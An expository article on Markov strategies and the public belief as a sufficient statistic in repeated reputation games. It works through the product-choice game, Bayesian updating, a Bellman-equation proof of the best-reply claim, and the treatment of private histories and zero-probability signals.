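# Markov strategies and the public belief as a sufficient statistic in repeated games of reputation

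## What does it mean to say that only the public belief matters?

A repeated game of reputation models a player who stays in the game permanently and meets a new opponent in every period. The opponents do not know what kind of player they face, so they use the record so far to estimate how likely each kind is, and act on that estimate. Economists have used such games to study how firms deter entrants and persuade customers of their quality, and how governments convince the public that they will hold inflation down or repay their debts.

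The record gets longer every period, and a theory in which behaviour can depend on every detail of it is hard to solve and rules out little. Analysts therefore often assume that players respond only to the public belief. Two firms with very different pasts but the same standing among buyers then act alike, and buyers treat them alike. Authors sometimes describe this simplification as "without loss of generality", a phrase that can refer to claims of very different strength.

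### The standard model

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, set out the usual model. Before play begins, chance draws the long-lived player's type from a distribution that everyone knows, called the prior. Only he learns his type. A normal type wants to maximise his payoff, while a commitment type mechanically follows a fixed rule, usually the same action in every period. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, most reputation models share this narrow form, in which only one player has private information and the only thing to learn about him is whether he is normal or committed.

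In each period the long-lived player and that period's short-lived player choose actions at the same time. A public signal y then appears with probability ρ(y|a), where a is the long-lived player's action. If the signal always reveals the action, monitoring is perfect. When the signal is noisy, as when a product sometimes breaks despite careful work, later opponents cannot be sure which action he took. The public history is the list of signals so far. The long-lived player also remembers his own actions and those of his opponents.

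Each short-lived player cares only about her payoff in her own period, so she has no reason to punish anyone or to try an action in order to learn from it. The normal type discounts future payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1 per period. His total payoff from the sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, … is (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …). The factor 1 − δ keeps this total on the scale of a single period, so a constant payoff of 2 gives a total of 2. His continuation payoff is the expected value of the same sum, starting from the current period.

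The public belief is the probability distribution over types given the public history. With one normal and one commitment type, it is a single number p, the probability of the commitment type. Wolitzky defines the long-lived player's reputation as this belief.

### The product-choice game

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the theory with a firm that chooses high effort (H) or low effort (L). *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) uses a version in which each buyer chooses a high-priced product (h) or a low-priced one (l) without seeing the firm's effort. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

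| | h | l |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| L | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the buyer does, low effort gives the firm one unit more than high effort, 3 instead of 2 if she chooses h and 1 instead of 0 if she chooses l. In a single period a normal firm therefore chooses L, the buyer responds with l, and both get 1. This is the only static equilibrium, even if players may randomise. Both would be better off with (H, h).

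Let q be the probability that a buyer assigns to H. Choosing h earns her 3q on average, and choosing l earns her 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. So h is at least as good as l exactly when q is at least 1/2, and she is indifferent when q is 1/2.

This q, and therefore a buyer's choice, depends on both the public belief p and the buyers' conjectured strategy for the normal type. If the commitment type always plays H and buyers conjecture that the normal type plays H with probability α, then q = p + (1 − p)α. When p is at least 1/2, a buyer chooses h whatever α is, but when p is 0.2, she chooses h only if α is at least 3/8.

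The belief constrains equilibrium outcomes even if players can also respond to other things. Dalkıran and Yüksel give the argument for perfect monitoring. A buyer who chooses l must have thought q was at most 1/2. If the firm then plays H, Bayes' rule moves the belief from p to p/q, which is at least twice as high. Starting from p = 0.01, six doublings take the belief to 0.64, after which buyers choose h. A firm that always plays H therefore meets at most six buyers who choose l. With δ = 0.99 it earns at least 2δ⁶, or about 1.88, so a normal firm earns at least that much in any equilibrium. Buyers use the belief in all of these equilibria, and the Markov restriction adds that players respond to nothing else.

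### Equilibrium with beliefs, and Markov strategies

The usual refinement of equilibrium for repeated games is subgame perfection, which requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that can stand alone. Manea, in *Game Theory*, points out that it adds no restriction when types are unknown, because then only the whole game can stand alone. The definition of equilibrium therefore has to include beliefs. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies strategies and a public belief for every public history. After every history, the normal type's strategy must maximise his continuation payoff, and the short-lived player's action must be her best choice given the belief and the conjectured strategy. Beliefs must follow from the prior by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, and the conjectured strategy must be the one the normal type uses.

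Bayes' rule does not apply after a signal that had zero probability. Kreps and Wilson (1982) found in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that beliefs after such a signal can be chosen with some freedom, but not arbitrarily. In their game between a monopolist and a series of entrants, some beliefs would tempt the monopolist to deviate and so destroy the equilibrium. This problem does not arise if every signal has positive probability under every action.

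A Markov strategy depends on the public history only through the current public belief. The long-lived player's strategy can also depend on his own type. A Markov equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in such strategies, so no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that is not Markov. In games with a last period, authors usually let Markov strategies depend on the date too, since the time left affects incentives.

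The product-choice game with perfect monitoring has a simple Markov equilibrium. While the belief is at its prior value, the normal firm plays H and buyers choose h. Once the belief has fallen to zero, the firm plays L and buyers choose l. Since both types play H at the prior, seeing H leaves the belief unchanged. The commitment type would never play L, so a single L takes the belief to zero permanently. The normal firm earns 2 per period if it keeps playing H. If it deviates to L, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, a discounted average of 3 − 2δ, so playing H is optimal if δ is at least 1/2.

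In a more forgiving version, the buyers choose l for ten periods after a lapse while the firm plays L, and then everyone goes back to H and h until the next lapse. This is also an equilibrium for δ a little above 1/2, but it is not Markov. The belief is zero in both the fifth and the fifteenth periods after the lapse, yet the players choose L and l in the fifth and H and h in the fifteenth. Their actions depend on the number of periods since the lapse, which cannot be recovered from the belief.

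Markov strategies can also be random. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that may be randomly replaced, unseen, by a new one. When p is at most 1/2, the normal firm plays H with the probability that keeps q at 1/2 (3/8 when p is 0.2), and when p is above 1/2, it plays L. They call the profile Markov because the firm's and the buyer's actions depend only on p.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1982, two papers on a puzzle posed by the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea of reputation as a probability. In the puzzle, a chain store faces a finite list of possible entrants. It will not fight the last one, since no later entrant remains to deter. So it has no reason to fight the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Kreps and Wilson let the entrants assign a small probability to the store enjoying a fight. They found an equilibrium in which the current probability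 is "a sufficient statistic for the history of play", meaning that it serves as well as the full record. They attributed this to luck and warned that equilibria with this structure are not generally available, and that with other payoffs in the same game an entrant must also look at the most recent rounds.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, defined a player's reputation as what others believe about his unknown characteristics. Kreps and Wilson had already used such a belief to summarize the history of play. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the firm could have any of a continuum of types, which makes the belief unwieldy, so they used a simple statistic in its place.

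Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, later gave a general rule for what a player may condition on in games where everyone sees all past actions. Researchers had mostly picked their state variables case by case, but Maskin and Tirole derived them from the game. They sorted the possible histories at each date into groups. A grouping is consistent if, whenever the other players' strategies depend only on the group, each player ranks his own continuation strategies the same way after every history in a group. They proved that there is exactly one coarsest consistent grouping, which merges as many histories as possible. Its groups are the payoff-relevant states, and a Markov strategy depends only on the current state.

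In an infinitely repeated game with no uncertainty about types, the continuation game is the same after every history, so a Markov strategy must treat all histories at a given date alike. In the product-choice game, the only Markov equilibrium is then (L, l) in every period. Uncertainty about the firm's type lets Markov strategies respond to past play, but it also takes the game outside Maskin and Tirole's theorem. They remark in a footnote that the proper concept for unknown preferences is Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players update their beliefs as they observe each other's actions. Using the public belief as the state in a reputation game therefore needs a separate justification.

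### A state that depends on strategies

A public belief depends on past signals and on the conjectured strategy, whereas a firm's capital stock depends on its past investment and on wear and tear, whatever anybody expected the firm to do. The same record can therefore lead to different beliefs. With p = 0.2, perfect monitoring and one observation of H, the belief stays at 0.2 if buyers conjecture that a normal firm always plays H, rises to 0.4 if they conjecture that it does so with probability 3/8, and jumps to 1 if they conjecture that it never does.

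In a Markov equilibrium, strategies also depend on the belief. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, attribute the difficulty of computing perfect Bayesian equilibria to this circular dependence between strategies and beliefs. The circularity does not arise in every game with hidden information. *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2016) distinguishes earlier models in which the belief update does not depend on strategies from models in which it does. Reputation games are of the second kind. Faingold and Sannikov (2007), in *Reputation Effects and Equilibrium Degeneracy in Continuous-Time Games*, accordingly describe a Markov equilibrium as one where the belief determines every player's action and how the next signal will change the belief.

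This circularity is a bigger problem for an analyst looking for an equilibrium than for the firm. Buyers cannot see the firm change its strategy, so if it departs from the strategy they conjecture, they still interpret signals as before. The firm can therefore take their interpretation as given. An analyst who considers a different equilibrium strategy for the firm must also change the buyers' conjecture, which changes what every signal implies.

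### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who restricts attention to Markov strategies "without loss of generality" could mean any of the following.

- Best-reply claim: if everyone else uses Markov strategies, a player has a best reply that is Markov. This concerns one player's decision with the other strategies held fixed, so it does not ensure that a set of such replies fits together.
- Existence claim: at least one Markov equilibrium exists. This requires strategies that are best replies to one another and that generate the very beliefs they respond to, but it allows any number of other equilibria with quite different payoffs.
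- Payoff claim: every equilibrium payoff is also the payoff of some Markov equilibrium. This covers all the equilibria of the game and not just one, though it lets players reach those payoffs by non-Markov behaviour.
- Uniqueness claim: every equilibrium is Markov. This is the most demanding, because it excludes non-Markov behaviour even where such behaviour would make no difference to payoffs.

If the game has an equilibrium, the uniqueness claim implies the payoff claim, which in turn implies the existence claim, but neither converse holds. Payoffs can match even when behaviour differs. For example, the equilibrium with forgiving buyers is not Markov, but the firm earns 2 in it, just as it does when buyers never forgive. The best-reply claim is not part of this chain of implications and is mainly a practical tool. Where it holds, an analyst can test a candidate Markov equilibrium by checking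 only Markov deviations.

Authors differ in which claim they make. Dalkıran and Yüksel make a payoff claim only for the long-lived player, and under an assumption about short-lived players who are indifferent between actions. Faingold and Sannikov (2011), in *Reputation in Continuous-Time Games*, give conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and Markov. This is stronger than the uniqueness claim, which would allow several Markov equilibria. Results in recent work still depend on which strategies are considered. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), which studies voters who decide whether to keep an officeholder, attributes part of its disagreement with a 2025 paper by Ali to Ali's focus on pure Markov strategies for incumbents. It defends mixed strategies partly because, without them, an equilibrium is not guaranteed for all parameter values.

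## Why does the belief summarise the past for a player facing Markov opponents?

The past matters to a firm that sells to Markov buyers only because it has shaped the public belief. The firm's costs and technology are the same in every period, and the buyers react only to the belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief should therefore leave the firm with the same problem. The best-reply claim makes this precise, and its proof mainly uses Bayes' rule and a discounted sum. The proof needs care in distinguishing what the firm does from what buyers think a normal firm does.

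### How a signal moves the belief

Suppose that there is one commitment type, which always plays the action c, and let p be its probability. Buyers conjecture that the normal type plays each action a with probability α(a|p). They therefore expect the signal y with probability ρ(y|c) from a committed firm and Σₐ α(a|p)ρ(y|a) from a normal one. By Bayes' rule, the belief after y is

φ(p, y) = pρ(y|c) / [pρ(y|c) + (1 − p) Σₐ α(a|p)ρ(y|a)].

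The numerator is the probability that the firm is committed and y appears, and the denominator is the total probability of y. With more types, the belief is a list of probabilities, μ. The same calculation for each type gives the next list, φ(μ, y). Dalkıran and Yüksel use a filter of this form for any finite number of commitment types, each of which may randomise.

Earlier signals enter the formula only through p. This requires both the buyers' choices and their conjecture about the firm to be Markov. If buyers thought a normal firm worked harder after a good signal followed by a bad one than after the reverse, α would depend on the order of the signals, and p alone would not determine the next belief.

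Suppose a good signal has probability 0.8 under high effort (H) and 0.3 under low effort (L). The commitment type always plays H and has prior probability 0.2, and buyers conjecture that the normal type always plays L. A good signal raises the belief from 0.2 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4, and a bad one then lowers it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.42) = 0.16. If the bad signal comes first, the belief falls to about 0.067 and the good signal then raises it to 0.16. The order makes no difference because a good signal always multiplies the odds of the commitment type by 8/3 and a bad one by 2/7.

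After either history, buyers make the same choices and interpret later signals in the same way. Any continuation that is optimal for the firm after good-then-bad is therefore also optimal after bad-then-good. After a good third signal, the belief is about 0.337 in both cases.

Under a different conjecture, buyers still expect L from a normal firm when the belief is at most 0.3, but expect H when it is above 0.3.

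| Signals so far | Belief if buyers always expect L | Belief if buyers expect H above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| good | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| good, bad | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| bad, good | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| bad, good, good | 0.337 | 0.337 |

Above 0.3, buyers now expect the same action from both types, so signals can't help tell them apart and the belief stops moving. If a good signal comes in the first period and a bad one in the second, the belief moves to 0.4 and stays there. If the bad signal comes first, both signals count and the belief ends at 0.16. A tally of good and bad signals would therefore no longer be an adequate summary, since one of each can lead to either belief. The belief itself is still adequate, because buyers at 0.4 make the same choice and ignore later signals however the firm got there.

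### What a deviation changes

Under the conjecture that a normal firm always plays L, a belief of 0.2 rises to 0.4 after a good signal and falls to 0.067 after a bad one. The firm cannot change these two values, but it can change how likely each is. If it plays L, a good signal has probability 0.3 and the next belief is 0.167 on average. If it plays H, the probability is 0.8 and the average is 0.333. Buyers do not know the firm's type, so they give a good signal probability 0.4 and expect the belief to stay at 0.2 on average. The firm knows its own effort, so it can predict whether the belief will rise or fall on average.

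If the firm could announce that it would play H when normal, and buyers believed it, signals would carry no information about the firm's type and the belief would stay at 0.2. Secretly playing H raises the average belief to 0.333 only because buyers still interpret signals as if a normal firm did not play H.

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out Bengt Holmström's labour-market model, which works in the same way. A worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and noise. Nobody knows his ability, and employers pay him the output they expect. To estimate his ability, they subtract from his output the effort they think he made. If he secretly adds a unit of effort, output rises by one unit but employers subtract the same amount as before, so they credit the extra unit to ability and noise. When ability and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an extra unit of effort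 in the first period raises his wage by 1/2 in the second period and 1/3 in the third. In equilibrium he makes the effort employers expect, so he does not fool them.

A proof has to keep this distinction in its equations. In the equilibrium condition of *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, the strategy a player is trying out determines his action probabilities, but the belief update still uses the equilibrium strategy. In Dalkıran and Yüksel's control problem, the filter instead uses whatever rule the long-lived player chooses for his actions, so changing the rule also changes what signals mean. They describe the relationship as leader and follower. This setup suits a firm whose strategy buyers know, as with the announcement above, but if the firm deviates in secret, the buyers' conjecture has to stay fixed.

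### The proof

The best-reply claim follows immediately for a short-lived player, because her best choice depends only on how likely the firm is to take each action. The public belief and the strategy she conjectures for the firm determine those probabilities.

The firm has a future to consider. Let b(μ) be the buyers' choice at belief μ, and let u(a, b(μ)) be the normal firm's payoff from action a, averaged over the buyer's choices if she randomises. Let V(μ) be the highest continuation payoff the firm can get when the belief is μ. If V depends on the past only through μ, it must satisfy

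V(μ) = maxₐ { (1 − δ)u(a, b(μ)) + δ Σ_y ρ(y|a)V(φ(μ, y)) }.

This is a Bellman equation. The first term is today's payoff, and the second is the discounted value of tomorrow's belief, averaged over the signals that action a may produce. As in the previous section's arithmetic, the action appears in u and in ρ(y|a) but not in φ.

The equation has exactly one bounded solution when there are finitely many actions and signals. Putting a bounded guess for V into the right-hand side gives a new function. If two guesses differ by at most ε at every belief, the resulting functions differ by at most δε, because the guesses enter only through the second term. Repeating the calculation therefore makes all guesses converge to the same function, which solves the equation. This holds even if b(μ) jumps, as it does where buyers switch to the high-priced product.

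It remains to show that no strategy, however elaborate, earns more than V. Let the firm's strategy depend on the full list of signals, the date, coin tosses and the firm's private record of its own actions. Suppose that the belief is μ₀ and that the strategy now selects a₀. Since V(μ₀) is the maximum over all actions, it is at least as large as what a₀ gives:

V(μ₀) ≥ (1 − δ)u(a₀, b(μ₀)) + δE[V(μ₁)],

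where E denotes the expected value and μ₁ is the next belief. The same inequality holds in the next period, whatever μ₁ turns out to be, and in every period after that. Substituting for V(μ₁), then for V(μ₂), and so on for n periods gives

V(μ₀) ≥ E[(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + … + δⁿ⁻¹uₙ₋₁)] + δⁿE[V(μₙ)],

where uₜ is the payoff in period t. V is bounded, so the last term vanishes as n grows. In the product-choice game V lies between 0 and 3, and with δ = 0.99 the term is below 0.0002 after 1,000 periods. What is left on the right is the strategy's total payoff, which is therefore at most V(μ₀).

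If the firm chooses, at each belief, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, every inequality above becomes an equality and the firm earns exactly V(μ₀). This strategy is Markov, and no other strategy does better after any history, which proves the best-reply claim. If the buyers' behaviour also varied with the date, the same argument would give a best reply that depends on the belief and the date. Dalkıran and Yüksel's results on optimal strategies take that form.

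*Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* proves a similar theorem for games in which all players are long-lived and have private types. The proof uses backward induction to compare V with the payoff of an arbitrary strategy in a game that stops at date T, with V as the final payoff. The difference between this game and the original disappears as T grows. The theorem has to assume that a bounded solution exists, because its equation must determine all the players' strategies and values together. In the firm's problem the buyers' behaviour is given, so the calculation with repeated guesses is enough.

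### Using the equation

In the product-choice game, H costs the firm one unit today whatever the buyer does, and in the numerical example it raises the probability of a good signal by 0.5. The Bellman equation therefore makes H optimal at belief p exactly when

0.5δ[V(φ(p, good)) − V(φ(p, bad))] ≥ 1 − δ.

An analyst can check a candidate strategy by computing its value at each belief and confirming that this condition holds wherever the strategy prescribes H, and fails or holds with equality wherever it prescribes L. The analyst does not need to consider longer deviations. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) note in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* that, for the firms in their model, a dynamic programming argument shows that it is sufficient to rule out profitable deviations lasting a single period.

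Suppose again that buyers always expect L from a normal firm, so they choose the high-priced product only when p is at least 1/2. A very patient firm that always plays L loses its reputation and earns about 1 per period. If it always plays H, buyers become almost certain that it is committed, and it earns about 2. It can do better by playing L when the belief is above some high threshold and H when it is below. The belief then stays near the threshold, buyers nearly always choose the high-priced product, and the firm has to play H only about 52% of the time. Its average payoff can come close to 2.48.

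That strategy is Markov but not part of an equilibrium, because buyers conjecture that a normal firm never works, while this one works about half the time. The best-reply claim still holds, because it does not require the buyers' conjecture to be correct.

### Belief states in single-agent control

The method comes from the theory of controlling systems that the controller cannot fully observe, such as a machine whose condition shows up only in noisy readings. Early treatments include Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) and Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965). The controller can replace the hidden condition with a probability distribution over the possible conditions, given the readings so far, and then solve the problem as if that distribution were an observable state. *The Optimal Control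 of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* treats the discounted problem with no final date, where the state space is the set of all such distributions.

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, stress that in these single-agent problems how the belief summarises the record does not depend on the controller's strategy. The controller knows which action he took, so he needs no conjecture about it. Buyers in a reputation game do not see the action, so they need a conjecture about it to interpret the signal.

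The belief also serves a different purpose in the two settings. A machine operator uses it to track something he does not know. A firm knows its own type and tracks the belief because buyers act on it. The firm sees every public signal and, in equilibrium, knows the conjecture, so it can calculate the belief exactly. Its decision problem therefore has a state it observes perfectly, even though the reputation problem arises from hidden information.

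### Information states and averaging

Tang and colleagues give a definition that separates what the proof needs from the particulars of the game. Take a summary of a player's history that he can update from its previous value and his new information, and hold the other players' strategies fixed. The summary is an information state under those strategies if it meets two conditions, whatever strategy the player himself uses:

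- Given the current action, the probabilities of the summary's next value depend on the history only through its current value.
- Given the current action, the expected current payoff depends on the history only through the summary's current value.

When buyers are Markov, the firm's current payoff and the distribution of the next public belief depend only on the firm's action a and the current belief μ, not on the rest of the record. The payoff is u(a, b(μ)), and the probability that the next belief is μ′ is the sum of ρ(y|a) over the signals y that move the belief from μ to μ′.

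A summary that works against some opponents may fail against others. Against the forgiving buyers described earlier, the firm earns 1 from playing L in the fifth period after a lapse but 3 in the fifteenth, even though the belief is the same, so the second condition fails. Adding the number of punishment periods remaining fixes the summary, because that number and the belief together determine what buyers do now and what they will do next. A firm facing non-Markov buyers may therefore need a non-Markov reply.

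The Bellman equation shows that some Markov strategy is optimal. Tang and colleagues also prove the Policy Equivalence Lemma, which covers strategies that are not optimal. Given any strategy, the player can average its prescriptions over all the histories that lead to the same information state at a given date, weighting each history by its probability under the original strategy. If he follows these averages instead, he gets the same expected payoff.

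In the numerical example, suppose that buyers always expect L from a normal firm and that the firm plays L in the first period. In the second period, it plays H after a good signal and L after a bad one. A good signal followed by a bad one has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while a bad signal followed by a good one has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Both histories lead to a belief of 0.16. In the third period, suppose the firm plays H after the first history and L after the second. The averaged strategy does not depend on the order of the signals, and at a belief of 0.16 it plays H with probability 0.06/0.27, or 2/9.

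Under both strategies the firm reaches 0.16 with probability 0.27 and plays H there with overall probability 0.06. Buyers make the same choice at 0.16 under both, so the expected payoff in that period is the same. The next belief depends only on 0.16 and the signal, so each belief in the fourth period also has the same probability under both strategies. The lemma's proof repeats this reasoning date by date. The averages can differ between dates even at the same belief, so the averaged strategy may depend on the date as well as the belief.

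The calculation held the buyers' conjecture fixed, but in equilibrium that conjecture must match the firm's strategy. If the strategy distinguishes good-then-bad from bad-then-good, buyers will expect different effort after the two histories and may choose differently. The belief is then no longer an information state for the firm, so the lemma does not apply and averaging does not establish the payoff claim.

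### Signals that had probability zero

The updating formula divides by the probability that buyers assigned to the signal. If neither type could have produced the signal under the conjectured strategy, the formula becomes 0/0. This never happens in the numerical example, because a good signal always has probability at least 0.3 and a bad one at least 0.2. Game theorists say that signals have full support when every signal has positive probability under every action.

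Perfect monitoring lacks full support, so if buyers expect both types to play H and then see L, Bayes' rule does not determine their new belief. The proof of the best-reply claim works with any updating rule φ(μ, y), but this means that the belief after an unexpected signal must depend only on the previous belief and that signal. If older details of the record could also affect it, two histories with the same belief might have different continuations.

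Under loose definitions of equilibrium, a player's behaviour can depend on private information that is irrelevant to payoffs. Tang and colleagues construct a two-stage game in which Alice privately sees the result of a coin toss that affects nobody's payoff, and then Bob moves. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not restrict beliefs after events of probability zero, so if Bob makes an unexpected move, Alice may draw one conclusion about him after heads and another after tails. She can then justify behaviour that depends on the coin, and this supports some equilibrium payoffs that are impossible if she has to ignore it. Sequential equilibrium is stricter because it derives beliefs from strategies in which every action has a small positive probability, and then lets the probabilities of unplanned actions shrink to zero. Alice must then hold the same belief about Bob however the coin fell.

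In most reputation models the commitment type cannot depart from its rule, so a single L takes the belief to zero for good, as in the product-choice equilibrium described earlier. Mailath and Samuelson point out that one can also model a commitment type as a player with unusual payoffs, for whom H is always the best action. The two versions usually behave alike, but they differ here because a player who merely prefers H could play L by mistake. Suppose that p is 0.2 and that the type who prefers H makes this mistake k times as often as the normal type. Even sequential equilibrium does not determine k, and the belief after L is 0.2k/(0.2k + 0.8), which is 0.2 when k is 1 and 0.8 when k is 16.

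Some authors therefore choose a rule directly. In *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, players draw no inference from an action of probability zero, so with permanent types the belief does not change. The best-reply claim still holds under such a rule, but the set of equilibria can change. If buyers drew no inference from L in the product-choice game with perfect monitoring, a normal firm could play L forever and earn 3 in every period, so the strategies in which it plays H at the prior would no longer form an equilibrium.

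Noldeke and van Damme show that leaving beliefs unrestricted after unexpected actions can support implausible equilibria. In their model, two firms bid over several periods for a worker who produces either 1 or 2. Even when both firms are certain that he produces 2, there is an equilibrium in which they offer him a wage of 1 and he accepts. If he refused, they would become certain that he produces only 1 and would go on offering 1. Bayes' rule allows this reversal because they had given refusal zero probability. If one firm bids more, both remain certain that he produces 2 and offer 2 from then on, so the higher bidder would need to offer almost 2 to attract him.

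A support restriction, which requires that a type whose probability has fallen to zero stay at zero, would rule out the reversal. *Support restrictions and sequential equilibria* (Madrigal, Tan and Werlang, 1987) studies such restrictions. Noldeke and van Damme prefer a condition based on incentives. Because waiting costs the more productive worker less, their condition requires firms to be certain that they face him after an unexpected refusal. This eliminates the collusive equilibria and leaves an essentially unique outcome.

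## Can the long-lived player ignore what only he has seen?

Unlike its buyers, a firm knows how hard it worked in each period, and it may have private information about how past buyers behaved. In the standard model, none of this helps it predict its future payoffs, even when buyers respond to the whole public history and not just to the public belief.

In the earlier numerical example, suppose that the public history is a single good signal, and compare a normal firm that worked with one that shirked and was lucky. The next buyer has seen the same signal in both cases, so she makes the same choice. Either firm has a 0.8 chance of another good signal if it works now and a 0.3 chance if it shirks. The same is true in every later period, so any plan for the future has the same expected payoff for both firms.

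A strategy is public if it depends only on the public history, not on what a player has privately seen or done. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, point out that when all players use public strategies, their beliefs about one another's past actions are irrelevant, because whatever a player thinks the others did, he expects the same distribution of future payoffs.

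### Nested information

Dalkıran and Yüksel also allow the long-lived player to receive private signals. In one of their examples, a consultant works for a series of firms. At each firm, a supervisor sees a noisy public signal of his effort and decides whether to recommend a bonus. The consultant never sees the recommendation, only a private signal that depends on it and on his own effort. He learns something from this signal about what the last supervisor did, but he no longer deals with her, and the next supervisor will act on the public signals alone.

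The central assumption is that information is nested, meaning that by the next period the long-lived player knows everything a short-lived player has seen. This is weaker than assuming that everyone sees the same signals, because the long-lived player may see more, but it rules out private signals for the short-lived players. Another assumption is that, given the current action, the public signal does not depend on any earlier action.

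Under these assumptions they prove a lemma for games with a last period. Given any strategies for the short-lived players, for every strategy of the long-lived player that uses his private record, there is a public strategy that gives him at least as high a payoff. The proof starts in the last period, with the signal written as a function of the current action and of noise independent of everything earlier. Given the public history, the normal type's expected payoff then depends on his action but not on his private record. Some action is best for each public history, and always choosing it does at least as well as letting the choice vary with the record. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period in turn, back to the first.

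The lemma does not require short-lived players to be rational. They may overreact to recent signals, for example, as long as they respond only to public ones.

### From a best reply to an equilibrium

The lemma holds the short-lived players' strategies fixed. Dalkıran and Yüksel caution that replacing one player's strategy may break an equilibrium, because the other players may no longer want to keep theirs. Averaging over the private record avoids this problem.

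Suppose in some equilibrium a normal firm plays H in the first period with probability 1/2, and after a good signal it repeats its first action. Among normal firms with a good signal, the share that played H is 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 8/11. The second buyer cannot see the firm's first action, so after a good signal she expects a normal firm to play H with probability 8/11.

If the firm instead ignores its first-period effort and plays H with probability 8/11 after any good signal, the buyer's expectation and choice stay the same. The next signal is as informative as before, so the public belief moves in the same way. The firm is willing to randomize because firms that worked and firms that shirked face the same future after a good signal. In the original equilibrium, H was optimal for one group and L for the other, so both actions must be optimal for both groups. Repeating this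 step after every public history produces an equilibrium in public strategies with the same payoffs.

As shown in the previous section, averaging over the order of public signals can break an equilibrium, because buyers see the order and may respond to it. Buyers never see the firm's effort, so they cannot respond when the firm stops basing its choices on its own past effort.

A perfect public equilibrium is an equilibrium in public strategies that remains an equilibrium from every public history onward. According to Dalkıran and Yüksel, an appendix of Fudenberg and Levine's *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994) shows that sequential equilibria and perfect public equilibria have the same payoffs in a similar infinitely repeated game. This result means the private record can be ignored when finding equilibrium payoffs, but strategies may still depend on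 the full public history, so it does not establish the payoff claim.

### After a secret deviation

A firm that departs from the buyers' conjecture knows that they are misreading its signals. Suppose again that buyers always expect L from a normal firm, but a normal firm secretly works and gets a good signal. The public belief rises from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas it would have stayed at 0.2 if buyers had known that a normal firm would work.

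The firm should still plan from 0.4. Another good signal will raise the belief to 0.64, and buyers will then choose the high-priced product. If the firm started from the "corrected" figure of 0.2 and applied the buyers' updating rule, it would predict a belief of 0.4 and expect buyers to keep choosing the low-priced product. The public belief is the right state because it determines what buyers do, even when the firm knows it is wrong.

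This relies on the firm knowing its own type. The worker in Holmström's labour-market model does not know his ability. In the earlier example, his secret extra unit of first-period effort raises the employers' estimate of his ability by 1/2 but leaves his own estimate unchanged, because he knows the extra output came from effort. If he then makes the effort they expect, his second-period output will fall short of their forecast by 1/2 on average. He therefore needs both estimates to predict his later wages. His choice of effort does not depend on either estimate, because in this model an extra unit of effort adds the same amount to later wages whatever anyone believes about his ability.

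### Two players with private pasts

With several long-lived players, the reduction to public strategies can fail even if all signals are public. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) warn that when actions are hidden, public strategies may not achieve some sequential equilibrium payoffs, because players can use their knowledge of their own past actions to correlate their play. A firm facing only short-lived buyers has nobody to correlate with, because each buyer leaves before she can use such knowledge.

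A player's own action can also make a public signal more informative. Suppose two partners each work or shirk, and both see whether the outcome is bad. A bad outcome has probability 0.2 if both work, 0.3 if one shirks and 0.9 if both shirk. For a partner who worked, a bad outcome is 1.5 times as likely if the other shirked as if the other worked. For a partner who shirked, it is three times as likely.

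This affects the expected loss from punishments that deter the other partner from shirking. Let d be his immediate gain from shirking, and let a bad outcome trigger a punishment that lowers his payoff by x. If the punisher worked, shirking raises the probability of punishment by 0.1, so x must be at least 10d. A partner who always works still has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10d, or 2d, from undeserved punishments. If the punisher shirked, the probability rises by 0.6, so x need only be d/0.6 and the expected loss is d/2. A player can therefore shirk occasionally and punish only after a bad outcome in a period when he himself shirked. Each punishment must be harsher because these occasions are rare, but the expected loss is still d/2 rather than 2d. No public strategy can do this, since the public history does not show who shirked.

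Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes make better use of information by letting their behaviour depend on their own past actions. They construct an equilibrium of the repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each player switches between two private states. A player cannot see the other's state but does not need to guess it, because his best strategy is the same in either case. An earlier version of the paper (2003) illustrates these gains in games with few possible signals and in games with many. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, had studied partnerships with only two public signals, where public equilibria always fall short of efficiency. He constructed a symmetric equilibrium in private strategies that beats the best symmetric public one.

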